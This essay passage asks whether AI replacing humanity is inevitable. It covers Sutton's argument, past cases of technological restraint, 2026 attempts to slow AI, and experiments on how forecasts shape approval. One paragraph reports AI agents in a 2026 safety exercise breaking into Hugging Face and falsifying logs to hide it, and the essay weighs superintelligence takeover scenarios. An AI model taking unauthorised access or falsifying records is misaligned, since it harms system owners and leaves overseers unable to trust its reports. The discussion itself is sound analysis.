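His claim that researchers will work out how intelligence works is plausible if they have unlimited time. He is less sure when they will. According to BetaKit, he had put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Someone deciding what to do this year needs to know whether succession is ten years away or three hundred, but the claim that it will happen eventually is compatible with either.

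There is no obvious technical reason for progress to stop at the human level. A program that matched a good engineer could run faster than the engineer can think, and its owner could make a thousand copies. So people would have to decide to stop, and some want governments to make that decision. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the risks of AI. An open letter is far from an enforced law, but whether researchers stop depends on what people choose and what governments allow, so Sutton's third step is as much a political forecast as a technical one.

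The step from intelligence to power is the hardest to assess. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival in the wild now depends on what people do with the forests, which suggests that a large enough gap in intelligence brings power. Among humans the connection is much looser. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not control it, and in 1954 the American government revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after he opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. People also get power from laws, money and the obedience of others. A superintelligence might acquire all of these or not need them.

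Some existing AI systems have taken access that nobody gave them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. This is evidence for Sutton's view, although breaking into a website is very different from holding power.

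Sutton gave a good reason for caution about this step. His best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that methods that rely on more computation have repeatedly beaten those that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that this was only an observation about 70 years of history and might not apply to the next 70. His fourth step also generalises from the past. The intelligent creatures of the past all evolved to survive and compete, but engineers may or may not give machines the same goals.

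Even if all four steps hold, they do not establish AI succession. The conclusion leaves open that augmented humans could end up in charge, so people would still exist. And those who gain power do not always get rid of everyone else. In most countries a small minority holds most of the power, and the rest of the population is still alive. To get from powerful AI to replacement, Sutton would need to add that the machines will want the land and energy people live on and won't care enough about people to leave them any. This may well be true of some possible machines, but his four steps don't show it.

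Suppose, for illustration, that each of Sutton's four steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right if the ones before it are. The chance that all four hold is then about 66 per cent. If the missing step, from powerful AI to the replacement of humanity, has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of replacement is about 33 per cent. Raising each of Sutton's steps to 99 per cent, with the missing step still at 50 per cent, raises the chance of replacement only to about 48 per cent. Either would be a terrifying risk, but replacement would not be inevitable.

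### Technologies that people have held back

History gives only mixed support to the common argument that AI is unstoppable because somebody always builds a useful technology in the end.

Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has produced a verified human clone in the three decades since, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. That year another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The restraint on altering human reproduction has therefore held fairly well, with at least one serious breach. But people have had little temptation to abandon it, because a cloned baby would give no country a military advantage and make no company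 rich.

Governments had more to gain from biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the treaty had no inspectors to check their account. Most countries do seem to have kept their promise, but a ban on superintelligence might be worth very little if one major military power secretly ignored it.

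The research group AI Impacts collects similar cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three that Jeffrey Heninger investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials. Geoengineering here means cooling the Earth, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and deliberately infect them to see if the vaccine works. The table's dates for these three come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

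| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Cloned babies | Since the late 1990s | Hardly anyone gains much from cloning, but AI promises money and military power |
| Biological weapons | Weapons programmes in most countries | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach | Both tempt armies, and both are easy to hide |
| Geoengineering | Deployment and most outdoor experiments | Since 1974 | Scientists stopped it at an early stage, which AI has passed |
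| Nuclear power | New plants in some countries | From 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany | Inspectors can recognise a reactor, but a data centre could be training an AI or updating a search engine |
| Challenge trials | Most trials that infect volunteers | Since 1974 | Committees must approve each trial in advance, and governments could require this for AI |

People have passed up some very large potential benefits. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. This restraint came mostly from social norms backed by regulation. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing something that would have worked. Accidents such as Fukushima also shaped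 opinion for decades.

AI Impacts mentions one major doubt about these cases: it is unclear who could have collected the benefits. A drug company would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier, since everybody wanted it anyway. AI companies expect to collect the benefits, so they have a stronger motive to continue. Norms can also be fragile when they depend on a few people. In 2006 the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

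AI may also leave less room for failure. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two reactors are about twice as bad as one, so for them, blocking half the reactors would prevent about half the harm. But if a single superintelligence could take over the world, preventing half of all superintelligences might only delay a takeover. This is the best argument for Sutton's first step, because the world would have to coordinate much better on AI than it did on nuclear power.

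The cases refute the idea that people always build whatever is useful, but they do not show that the restraint was right. A technology's rejection is no better evidence about its merits than its adoption. The AI Impacts summary calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and people probably died because doctors did not run challenge trials.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

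On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, which would have been a larger request.

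The companies did pause some of their own training. In August OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned run only on the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In late September, after more incidents with its agents, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. These pauses show that a company can stop training, but they are weak evidence that it can stay stopped while its rivals continue, since OpenAI had already resumed once.

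Governments also have some control. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under American export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted access to it after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. It is hard to call a technology uncontrollable when officials can get its makers to withdraw it for weeks. But officials only limited who could use finished models, and a company can keep developing a more capable system while those limits are in place.

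In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, because the other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If institutions are that slow, the means of control may exist but be put in place too late.

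President Trump has resisted most of this. When executives called for a slowdown in September, he replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). By November he had softened a little, saying in a television interview that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). But on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). SI is short for superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI.

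The United States and China have nevertheless agreed to hold regular discussions, starting by November, and to have a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the Shenzhen summit, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States had tightened its limits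 on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met.

Nothing the two countries have announced would slow the development of AI. Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report what goes wrong, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

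By late 2026, governments and companies had held back particular models for weeks, but nobody had shown that the whole field could be held back for years. That is a good reason to expect AI to keep advancing in the near future, but a much weaker one to think that nobody will ever be able to stop it, since countries have usually built institutions to control a technology only after it frightened them.

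### What "inevitable" can mean

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei called the coming of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In the same essay he urged people to act quickly to avoid a catastrophe. These statements are consistent if he meant that powerful AI will come in any case but its effects are not yet settled.

A doctor might tell a patient that a heart attack is inevitable, meaning that he will have one unless he stops smoking. He would be wrong to take this as a reason to keep smoking. Sutton's prediction is similar, because it depends on people failing to coordinate. He may be right that they will fail, but a forecast that assumes people won't act cannot show that acting would be useless. An event can also be inevitable because people are bound to choose it, as Cohen said of Marx's revolution, but those people could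 still have reasons not to choose it.

The ancient Greeks knew a version of this confusion as the lazy argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, the doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

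Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* likens the lazy argument to modern claims that AI will shape the future whether people like it or not, and that opposing it is as hopeless as the hand weavers' resistance to mechanical looms. Its author, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls such claims misleading.

Belief that an event is inevitable can also help bring it about, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. Trump defended America's pursuit of AI by saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." If Chinese officials think the same about the United States, both countries will race, and each will have correctly predicted what the other would do.

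How much a company's beliefs about its rival matter depends on what each company wants. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause AI development, with invented payoffs. If both pause, each gets 10, because the danger falls. If both race, each gets 4. If only one pauses, it gets nothing and its rival gets 8. A company should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If both companies are convinced that nobody will slow down, both will race, and the forecast will come true. A forecast that both will pause would also come true if both had good reason to believe it.

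Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder case. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the company that races alone gets 12 instead of 8. Trust then doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would pause would still race. But a government could fine any company that raced. With a fine of 3, racing alone would bring only 9, so a company that trusted its rival to pause would want to pause too.

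It is hard to know which case the real companies are in. More than a thousand of their employees have signed a statement saying they want a way to slow down together, which suggests many would prefer a joint pause to winning alone. But signing requires little sacrifice, and the companies' shareholders have not signed.

### Resistance when the outcome is almost or entirely certain

Suppose Sutton is nearly right, and AI will almost certainly replace humanity. According to the futility claim, nobody should then resist. Whether that is good advice depends on what resistance could achieve and what its downsides would be.

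Suppose that replacement would be a loss of 1,000 units of value and that a campaign against it would use up 5. If the campaign has a 2 per cent chance of preventing the loss, its expected benefit is 2 per cent of 1,000, or 20 units, which leaves 15 after subtracting the 5 used. The campaign is worth running even though it has a 98 per cent chance of failing, and it would be worth running at any chance of success above half a per cent.

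Now suppose that the chance of preventing replacement is zero. People may still be able to affect how it happens. Good terms might mean that people alive today live out their lives in peace, that the change takes two centuries instead of two years, or that the successors are conscious. Suppose such terms are worth 200, and that a campaign costing 5 raises the chance of getting them from 30 to 40 per cent. The expected benefit is 10 per cent of 200, or 20, which leaves 15 after subtracting the cost, the same as before. So in this example, when defeat becomes completely certain instead of almost certain, what people should campaign for changes, but the campaign is worth just as much.

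Sutton should welcome a campaign of this kind. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, and if nothing can stop the change, people can make it voluntary only by bargaining over its terms.

British hand weavers could not keep power looms out of the country, and many of them ended up poor. But campaigners who accepted that the factories were there to stay got Parliament to pass a law in 1847 that limited the work of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. The campaigners had good reason to seek this law even though industry was inevitable.

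The figures are invented, and with real ones, giving up could be the better choice. If a campaign can neither prevent replacement nor improve the terms, it loses 5. If it provokes a crackdown that makes good terms less likely, it loses more. Even a campaign worth 15 is a mistake if the same people could spend their time on something worth 40. One person's letter to her representative will also have a far smaller chance of success than a whole campaign, though it takes much less effort. In some of these cases the futility claim is good advice, but it doesn't change the loss of 1,000, which the calculation already included.

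### Duty, acceptance and lost causes

Someone might object that if nobody can prevent replacement by AI, nobody has a duty to prevent it. Many philosophers accept the principle, usually associated with Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can". For example, a lifeguard who cannot reach a drowning swimmer has no duty to save him.

If a woman cannot reach a drowning man, she has no duty to save him, but his death is still terrible and she still ought to call for a boat. She is also to blame if she could not reach him because she was drunk. Similarly, a company that helped start a race to build superintelligence could hardly excuse itself later by saying the race had become impossible to stop. No single engineer can prevent AI succession by resigning, but it would not happen if every engineer resigned. The principle that people are only obliged to do what they can may therefore excuse the single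 engineer from a duty to prevent it, while leaving all of them with a duty to try to organise.

The Stoics offer a different reason to stop objecting. Epictetus taught that people suffer because they want to control things that are not up to them. This view has considerable merit. Lying awake every night worrying about superintelligence would not make it any less likely, and a person who slept might do better work.

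Some Stoics went further, and Chrysippus came close to moral futurism. Epictetus quotes him as saying that he normally pursued health, but would pursue illness if he knew he was fated to be ill now. His reason was the Stoic belief that a perfectly good divine mind arranges everything that happens, so whatever happens must be for the best. Most people who welcome AI succession can't use that reason. Without such a mind, a Stoic can still recommend facing the inevitable calmly, but not approving of it.

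Stoics did not always give in to what they could not prevent. Cato the Younger, the most admired Roman Stoic, fought for the republic against Caesar and killed himself in 46 BC rather than accept a pardon. The poet Lucan later wrote that the winning cause pleased the gods, but the losing cause pleased Cato. Hegel thought history had made the end of the republic necessary. Cato could have agreed that the republic would end and still fought for it.

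People can have good reasons to fight for a lost cause. The Jews who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw ghetto in April 1943 did not expect to win. They wanted to choose how they died and to let the world know that they had resisted, and they did both. A lost cause may also help a later one, as failed slave revolts helped persuade some people in Britain that slavery could not last. This last reason would disappear if AI replaced humanity completely, unless the machines cared, but the wish not to take part in something terrible would remain.

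The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in 1973 that fits many people who work on AI. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do it with more enthusiasm. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, that George would be spending his life on work he believes is wrong. An AI researcher might take a similar job anyway, hoping to make the result a little safer, and she might be right. But "somebody else will do it" is at best an argument about what difference she makes, and it doesn't show that the work is worth doing.

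Losing does not make a cause good either. After the American Civil War, defenders of the Confederacy called its defeat "the Lost Cause" and praised the nobility of its soldiers, who had fought for slavery. Cato may have been wrong too, because the Roman republic served aristocrats like him much better than it served its slaves and its conquered provinces. But that criticism does not depend on Caesar's victory, since anyone could have made it before he crossed the Rubicon.

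## Experiments on how expecting a change makes people approve of it

Popper suspected that moral futurism appeals to people because they want to be on the winning side, and Orwell said much the same of Burnham. Neither cited experiments, but psychologists have since run some, usually by telling people that an outcome is likely or certain and then asking how much they like it.

In the American election of 1980, people who expected Ronald Reagan to win also tended to prefer him. An ordinary survey can't show whether they came to like him because they expected him to win, or expected him to win because they liked him. To find out, an experimenter has to change what people expect and see whether their preferences change too.

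### Bush, Gore and tuition fees

In the week before the presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). The survey opened with a forecast from experts who had supposedly called the last four presidential elections to within one per cent. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

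Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher the more likely each seemed to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07, which doesn't match the test statistic printed beside it). The researchers gave no standard measure of the size of these shifts. On a rough calculation from their other statistics, the forecast alone accounts for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and party for more than a third.

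The 88 people who belonged to neither party showed no such pattern, which doesn't fit well with Popper's explanation. If people simply want to be on the winning side, those without a party should find it easiest to join. Kay and colleagues think that the partisans were preparing themselves for disappointment, like Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. They call the opposite adjustment, finding merits in something unwelcome that is coming, a "sweet lemon". A Republican who thought slightly better of Gore on hearing that he would win was probably consoling himself rather than changing sides.

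People can also learn from a forecast of votes how many others support a candidate, so they may have been following the crowd. The second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Different students read about a very large rise, a very small rise, a very large cut or a very small cut. Students rated a large change more favourably the likelier it was, even when it was a rise. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes. The effect was again modest. The interaction between likelihood and size accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while whether fees went up or down accounted for more than half.

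The difference between large and small changes may explain why William and Claire McGuire had earlier found no such effect when they asked students about events such as higher ticket prices for major sports matches. People don't need to console themselves about things they hardly care about. But a student told that a large rise was 80 per cent likely might also infer that the university badly needed the money, and sensibly mind the rise less for that reason.

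### Restrictions that are certain and restrictions that might fail

Other experiments had suggested the opposite for decades. In one from 1966, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift. Psychologists call this reactance. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

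In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than the first group did (a standardised coefficient of 0.26, where zero means no effect). Students who thought it could still fail liked them less, though that coefficient, −0.18, fell just short of statistical significance. Among students who drove often, the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40, but neither belief had a clear effect among those who seldom drove. Each group had only about 25 students, so the true effects could be quite different in size.

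The second experiment had 258 participants living in the United States and concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. It also tested whether people treat a law's certainty as a sign that it is a good law. Half the participants read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. If they were only judging the ban's merits from its certainty, both groups should have been affected, but only those who would have to obey the ban were. They said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when they were told the ban was certain, and more when they were told it might fail, even if the chance of failure was "quite small". This difference between the two countries accounts for at most about 9 per cent of the variation in the answers.

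A columnist who says that identity cards are coming, hoping to make people accept them, may instead make objectors angrier if they think that four members of parliament could still change sides. His forecast is likely to soften their opposition only if they believe it completely. Anyone who wants a change accepted therefore has a motive to describe it as certain when it is only probable.

The results of the two sets of experiments don't fully agree. Stanford students viewed a large fee rise more favourably when its chance was 80 per cent, well short of certain, but drivers who heard that a ban was very likely turned against it. Perhaps a fee rise doesn't feel like a loss of freedom, or perhaps mentioning a vote reminded the drivers that somebody could still stop the ban.

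Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they were mentally busy with another task. An objector who reads the identity-card bill may therefore be harder to win over than someone who glances at a headline about it.

Laurin and colleagues also suspected that people would not rationalise some restrictions, however certain they were. They gave the example of an announcement that the American government would arrange all marriages from now on. Testing reactions to this in a laboratory would be a bad-winner test, but they didn't run one. The restrictions they did use were mild and had some arguments in their favour, so the results don't show how far certainty could reconcile people to something monstrous.

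### Attitudes just before and just after a change

In these experiments the forecasts were mostly made up. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked at three real changes and compared people's attitudes in the days before and after each one took effect. So soon after a change, people have had little chance to learn how well it works. A driver who comes to like a new road toll after a year, by contrast, may have noticed that the streets are clearer, and her approval would then be evidence in the toll's favour.

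The first change was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited people through Facebook, 29 of them before the ban and 50 in the week after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group thought better of the ban and was less inclined to think it infringed people's rights. But the groups were small and made up of different people, and those who chose to answer after the ban may have differed from the others from the start.

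The second study was better designed, because Laurin questioned the same people twice. In 2015 Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on the patios of bars and restaurants. Laurin asked 248 smokers in the province to estimate how much of their smoking they did in those places. About half were asked again two days before the ban and gave much the same estimate. The rest were asked again two days after it and said they had smoked there less than they had first reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem less of a loss. They may also have been playing down a habit that had just become illegal.

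The third change was Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December, again in mid-January, and again within three days of the ceremony. She had registered her plan of analysis in advance, which prevents a researcher from picking the analysis with the most striking result. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative, though this ratio doesn't measure how far their views moved. The shift appeared even among people who thought he had performed badly on inauguration day and those who said they had learned nothing new about him. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the shift accompanied a growing sense that his presidency was real.

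The ceremony itself may explain part of the change. William Howell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues studied how people responded to two of Trump's early public performances, including the inauguration. According to the university's Center for Effective Government, people with the lowest opinion of him beforehand changed their views most on whether he could fulfil the duties of his office. The flags and the former leaders on the Capitol steps affected them far more than the speech did. The ceremony is a weaker explanation for the people in Laurin's survey who disliked the performance but warmed to him anyway.

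*Brexit and Trump*, a study of British and American voters, disputes the idea that people come to support whatever has become inevitable. After the election, voters who had wanted to keep the existing system supported Trump much less than those who had wanted to change it, by 3.31 standard deviations. But this compares the two groups only after the election, so it can't show whether either group's views had changed. The two findings are compatible if Trump's opponents disliked him slightly less in late January than they had in December.

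Nobody in mid-January seriously doubted that Trump would take office, yet attitudes improved again once he had. The size of the shift also seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage moved opinion less. If people adjust their opinions to power, Laurin's results suggest that present power affects them more than future power. That would be closer to moral positivism than to moral futurism.

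A brief search found no independent replication of Laurin's three studies. Laurin or Kay also helped run the experiments on the election, tuition fees, speed limits and phones, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers.

### Trends in what other people do

The experiments on restrictions concern changes that somebody imposes, but many changes happen because people copy each other. In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (2017), Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton report three online experiments and two field experiments on whether people copy a trend before most others have joined it.

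The best-known experiment took place at a café on Stanford's campus, where 304 staff and graduate students filled in a short survey while they queued. Some read that 30 per cent of Americans make an effort to limit how much meat they eat. Others read that people had started to eat less meat. A control group read neither statement. Of those who read about the trend, 34 per cent ordered a lunch without meat, compared with 17 per cent of those who read the plain figure and 21 per cent of the control group. If the groups were of equal size, the true difference between the first two groups could be from about 5 to 29 percentage points.

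Sparkman and Walton's main explanation is "preconformity", in which people who hear of a trend imagine a future where the new behaviour is normal and conform to it in advance. This is perhaps the closest laboratory parallel to moral futurism, although ordering lunch doesn't require a moral judgement. They also proposed that a trend leads people to reconsider the obstacles to changing. A diner might think that if so many others are managing with less meat, it must be easier than she supposed. It is reasonable for her to treat the trend as evidence of what other people have found possible.

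Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects or none:

- Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption*, put similar messages on menus. Vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points in three experiments, not always significantly. In the fourth, at an expensive Italian restaurant, they fell by 3.7 points.
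- Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024), in *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, tested 1,294 British adults online. Overall, reading about the trend did no more than reading a fixed figure to change their attitudes, interest or intentions, or what they said they ate over the following week. Adding a picture of the trend did strengthen its immediate effect.
- Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026), in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, combined 79 studies of environmental behaviour and found correlations of between 0.03 and 0.10. Even the higher figure means that the message accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in what people do.

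Some of these failures have simple explanations. In one trial in workplace cafeterias, only three of the 155 customers interviewed afterwards could correctly recall the message about the trend. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a post on the blog Regression to the Meat, describes this trial and several others, and asks whether the signs could be made bigger. People may also have known about the trend already. In an earlier British study by Aldoh and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of participants expected meat-eating to decline, so the control group may have had the same expectation as the treatment group.

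These excuses don't apply to Regression to the Meat (2024). Weikertová and colleagues found that their messages changed what people believed about the trend toward eating less meat, but not whether they preferred a meatless diet. When they combined the results of such experiments, they estimated the effect on preferences for vegetarian meals at 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. This is direct evidence against preconformity, because people accepted that the trend was real but hardly changed their preferences. Sparkman and Walton's café result was probably a large overestimate.

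### Surveys about AI

It would be useful to know whether people who think AI is inevitable approve of it more, or want less regulation of it. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured this. Researchers have asked the public plenty of related questions:

- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced kinds.
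- *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a German survey, also from 2023, to map how people's opinions about AI hang together. It finds that those who focus on risks and those who focus on opportunities form their opinions differently.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for regulation in several countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, and relates it to things such as age, education and views about risk.

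Researchers could test this effect fairly easily by telling some people that nothing can stop superintelligence, telling others that governments could still prevent it, and asking both groups whether they would welcome it and how strictly governments should control it. The questions need to be separate because someone who thinks AI is unstoppable might dread it and want strict rules for that reason.

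The experiments on speed limits and phones suggest that the first group would dislike superintelligence less, and that people who thought it very likely but still avoidable would dislike it more. This is only a guess, because losing the use of a phone at the wheel is a small matter compared with losing control of the world, which most people might find too abhorrent to rationalise. Kulveit's suggestion that people who build AI comfort themselves by believing in succession is also plausible given Kay's results, but none of these experiments tested AI developers.

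### How far to discount approval that follows a forecast

Most of these researchers asked people what they wanted or how they felt, not what they thought was right. A student can mind a fee rise less without deciding that it is just. People in the San Francisco study became less inclined to think that the bottle ban infringed anyone's rights, which is closer to a change in moral opinion, but the study had only 79 participants. The evidence that certainty changes what people morally approve of is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes what they like.

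In an invented example, 100 people have read a bill to introduce identity cards, and 40 of them approve. They then hear that the bill is certain to pass, and 55 approve, though they have learned nothing else about it. The extra 15 approvals give the rest of us no reason to think better or worse of the cards, because those people would have changed their minds after hearing the forecast whether or not the cards were a good idea. The original 40 approvals are as good or bad a guide as before.

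The bias also works in the other direction. If the 100 had heard that the bill was certain to fail, approval might have dropped to 30, and the ten who changed their minds would have had no better reason than the 15 did. Kay and colleagues found that people thought less of an outcome when it seemed unlikely ("sour grapes") and more of it when it seemed likely ("sweet lemons"). Someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence may therefore talk himself into thinking that it would have been worthless, just as someone who expects it to arrive may talk himself into welcoming it. The experiments apply to critics of AI succession as well as to its supporters.

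People can check themselves for this bias to some extent. The bad-winner test keeps the prediction and changes the winner. Someone who has recently come to support the identity cards can instead keep the law the same and change the prediction, by imagining that the bill is going to fail. If she would then lose interest in the cards, she should judge them again on what she knows about fraud, cost and the powers of officials. Her earlier opposition isn't automatically more reliable, since she may have formed it when everyone expected the bill to fail.
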